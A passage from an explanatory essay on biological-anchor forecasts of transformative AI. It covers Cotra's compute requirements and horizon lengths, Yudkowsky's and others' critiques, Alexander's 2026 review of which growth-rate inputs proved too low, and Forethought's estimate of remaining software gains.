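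H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience is needed to tell whether the model did well on an example. Feedback comes almost immediately when a model predicts the next word, but might take years when it learns to run a company. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Her median estimates of training compute therefore range from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ FLOP for long ones.

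The low end agrees with the later Chinchilla scaling law (2022), under which a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters should train on 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. That training would take 1.1 × 10³¹ FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens).

Cotra's remaining anchor uses the genome, which is under a billion bytes. Under this anchor, a transformative model needs about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, but each training example takes a very long time, as a generation does in evolution.

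Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) uses the brain only to limit the size of the model. Dewey assumes that a network could match the brain at any task that takes a person a second or less if it did one second of the brain's work each time it ran. Such a network would use 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP each time and, at 10 FLOP per parameter, need 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters. Dewey doubles this because a network that makes the best use of its training compute is larger than one trained until it stops improving.

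He means the result as an upper bound, since most tasks probably need only part of the brain. For longer tasks, the model would need to string one-second steps together. He considers it a reasonable bet that it could, but doesn't demonstrate it.

### From FLOP to a date

As Epoch AI explains in a visual guide to Cotra's report, her framework asks how much compute transformative AI needs and when developers will have that much. Three trends close the gap: developers spend more, each dollar buys more FLOP, and better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed. If all three are steady,

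years = log(FLOP needed ÷ FLOP of today's largest run) ÷ log(combined yearly growth).

OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train. A typical requirement in Cotra's model is 12 orders of magnitude higher. If the three trends together give 3.6-fold growth a year, the gap closes after 21.6 years, in 2042. Cotra's own central date was around 2050, because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

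At that growth rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only 1.8 years. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds every year.

Better algorithms could also bring the larger anchors within physical limits. A run of 10³⁸ FLOP is far above the latency wall of 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP for a three-month run, but Cotra's requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became 4.5 million times as efficient, the same result would take 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Reaching that efficiency would take 58 years if efficiency grew 1.3-fold a year and 14 years if it tripled every year.

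### Moravec's forecasts and Yudkowsky's objection

Moravec had made a similar forecast in 1988. He put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and expected computers with human-level intelligence by about 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s without coming close to human abilities. He and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made similar forecasts, knew that a computer also needs the right software, but Moravec thought computing power determined how fast AI would progress.

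In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cited this failure as a precedent in a critique of Cotra's report. According to a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, reproduced in *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky thinks Moravec went wrong by ignoring the computing needed for training. Cotra includes training, so the precedent counts less against her, but it still shows that such a forecast can fail because its author left out a factor.

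Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can't infer anything about one from a figure for the other. He draws an analogy with electrical power. The brain uses 20 watts, but nobody should have expected machines to think once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

Defenders of the anchors can reply that compute has proved a better measure of AI progress than power consumption would have been. Alexander (2026) finds in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that models have improved since 2020 mainly because developers used more compute and used it more efficiently, as Cotra expected. This supports using FLOP to compare neural networks with each other, but it doesn't show that a FLOP in a neural network is worth the same as a FLOP in a brain, which is the assumption Yudkowsky rejects.

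He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Building an aeroplane became possible between 1900 and 1920, and more of the same engines and materials wouldn't have been enough without the right design. Alexander replies that no comparable break had occurred by February 2026. Reasoning models changed one trend in 2024, but he considers the effect too small to matter in a forecast that spans 12 orders of magnitude.

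Yudkowsky's argument about the date doesn't depend on such a break. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. So he expected transformative AI to arrive before Cotra's date, either because existing methods would work sooner than she expected or because better ones would replace them. Alexander thinks events have so far supported the first possibility.

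### What the record shows about the lifetime anchor

Developers passed the lifetime anchor, about 10²⁴ FLOP, years ago. By Epoch AI's estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, 20 times the anchor, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, 500 times the anchor. Both models outperformed most people at some tasks, but neither could do everything an educated adult can. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP was therefore not enough to match an educated adult with the methods of the time.

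Training runs have already exceeded the lifetime anchor unless the brain's speed is very high. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok 4's training used. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would come to 10³⁰ FLOP, which no developer has reached.

People learn from much less text than large language models do. A person who listened to speech without a break for 10⁹ seconds, at 2.5 words a second, would hear 2.5 billion words, or about 3 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 5,000 times as many. People also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, so the comparison overstates how little data they need, but it suggests that the brain's learning method or its inherited structure greatly reduces the amount they need.

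### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra revised her own forecast in 2022, moving her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. She attributed most of the changes to further thought and discussion, not to events. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that even 2040 probably no longer reflected her view, and that most forecasts for human-level AI at that time fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Her assumptions about growth can be compared with data, but comparing her date with newer forecasts can't show which is right.

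Alexander does this with figures that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's research. Crox was checking a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's work to include AI systems that speed up AI research. The expected growth in compute below is what Alexander's other figures imply:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson expected | Later data | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest runs | 2.8× | 3.6× | 1.3× |
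| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× | 2.3× |
| Both together | 3.6× | 10.7× | 3.0× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error. A factor-of-3 error each year compounds to a factor of about 230 in five years. In the simple calculation above, growth of 10.7-fold a year closes the gap of 12 orders of magnitude in 11.7 years, which moves the date from 2042 to 2032.

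Cotra's spending forecast was one of her better predictions. She expected a training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, roughly twice the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Her model left out the fact that the largest runs lasted longer each year.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study by OpenAI researchers. They retrained six image-recognition models published from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do. Her rate of 1.3-fold a year halves the compute needed about every 32 months, while the later data imply a halving about every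 8 months.

Her adjustment explains about 30 percent of the error in this input, and the rest comes from the study she relied on. Later research found that the measured rate of progress varies by an order of magnitude between tasks. It is slower on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains.

The errors in the growth rates all made progress look slower, so they didn't cancel. They may also share a cause. When AI becomes more useful, companies spend more on chips and hire more researchers to improve algorithms.

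Errors in the anchors did largely cancel. According to Alexander, the estimates barely change if we drop every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors balance. He isn't sure whether this reflects good design or luck. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's figure.)

Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a model needs to learn from an example, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Alexander also considers the shortest horizon refuted, because AI systems can already complete tasks that take people hours. But a model trained mostly to predict the next word has a very short horizon and may still complete long tasks, so task length doesn't settle which of Cotra's horizons was right.

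The anchors may matter more than Alexander suggests. He reports that Crox got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. The new growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox based the lower requirement on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks.

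Two critics had found the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on just a few inputs. He focused on the falling price of computing but also noted that her forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image recognition. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this input. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that using single values for the growth rates instead of ranges made her forecast overconfident. Her forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast at the time of Alexander's review.

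### Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude

In March 2025, Forethought also used the lifetime figure to estimate how much AI software could improve. It compared 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime with 10²⁹ for training GPT-6. GPT-6 did not yet exist, so Forethought assumed that compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the trained model and a person got equally useful results from each operation, the model's training would be 10⁵ times less efficient than a person's learning, and software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

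Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because the brain isn't the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study and learn little from much of what they see and hear, and the brain gets too little experience for its size. Evolution also had to build brains from living cells. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The first five depend on inputs that could easily be wrong. The first section's range for GPT-6 Astra's training compute is 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With those values, the gap between the model and a human lifetime is 2.4 to 4.5 orders of magnitude, and the midpoint of the total falls to between 9.4 and 11.5. Carlsmith's range for the brain adds two orders of magnitude of uncertainty in each direction, so at the extremes the gap between the model and a lifetime is 0.4 or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

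The assumption of equal usefulness is harder to test. Forethought acknowledges that an operation in GPT-6 might be more or less useful than one in a brain. Some of the extra compute wasn't wasted if the model knows more law, medicine and programming than any one person, though the gap would be larger if it still fails at things most adults find easy. Yudkowsky's objection also applies, because if operations in brains and chips aren't comparable, the ratio of 10⁵ doesn't measure inefficiency.

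The remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which make up more than half of the midpoint, come from judgements about how far learning could improve on the brain. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take 25 years. Forethought's note considers the possibility that AI systems will do the research themselves and achieve that gain much sooner.
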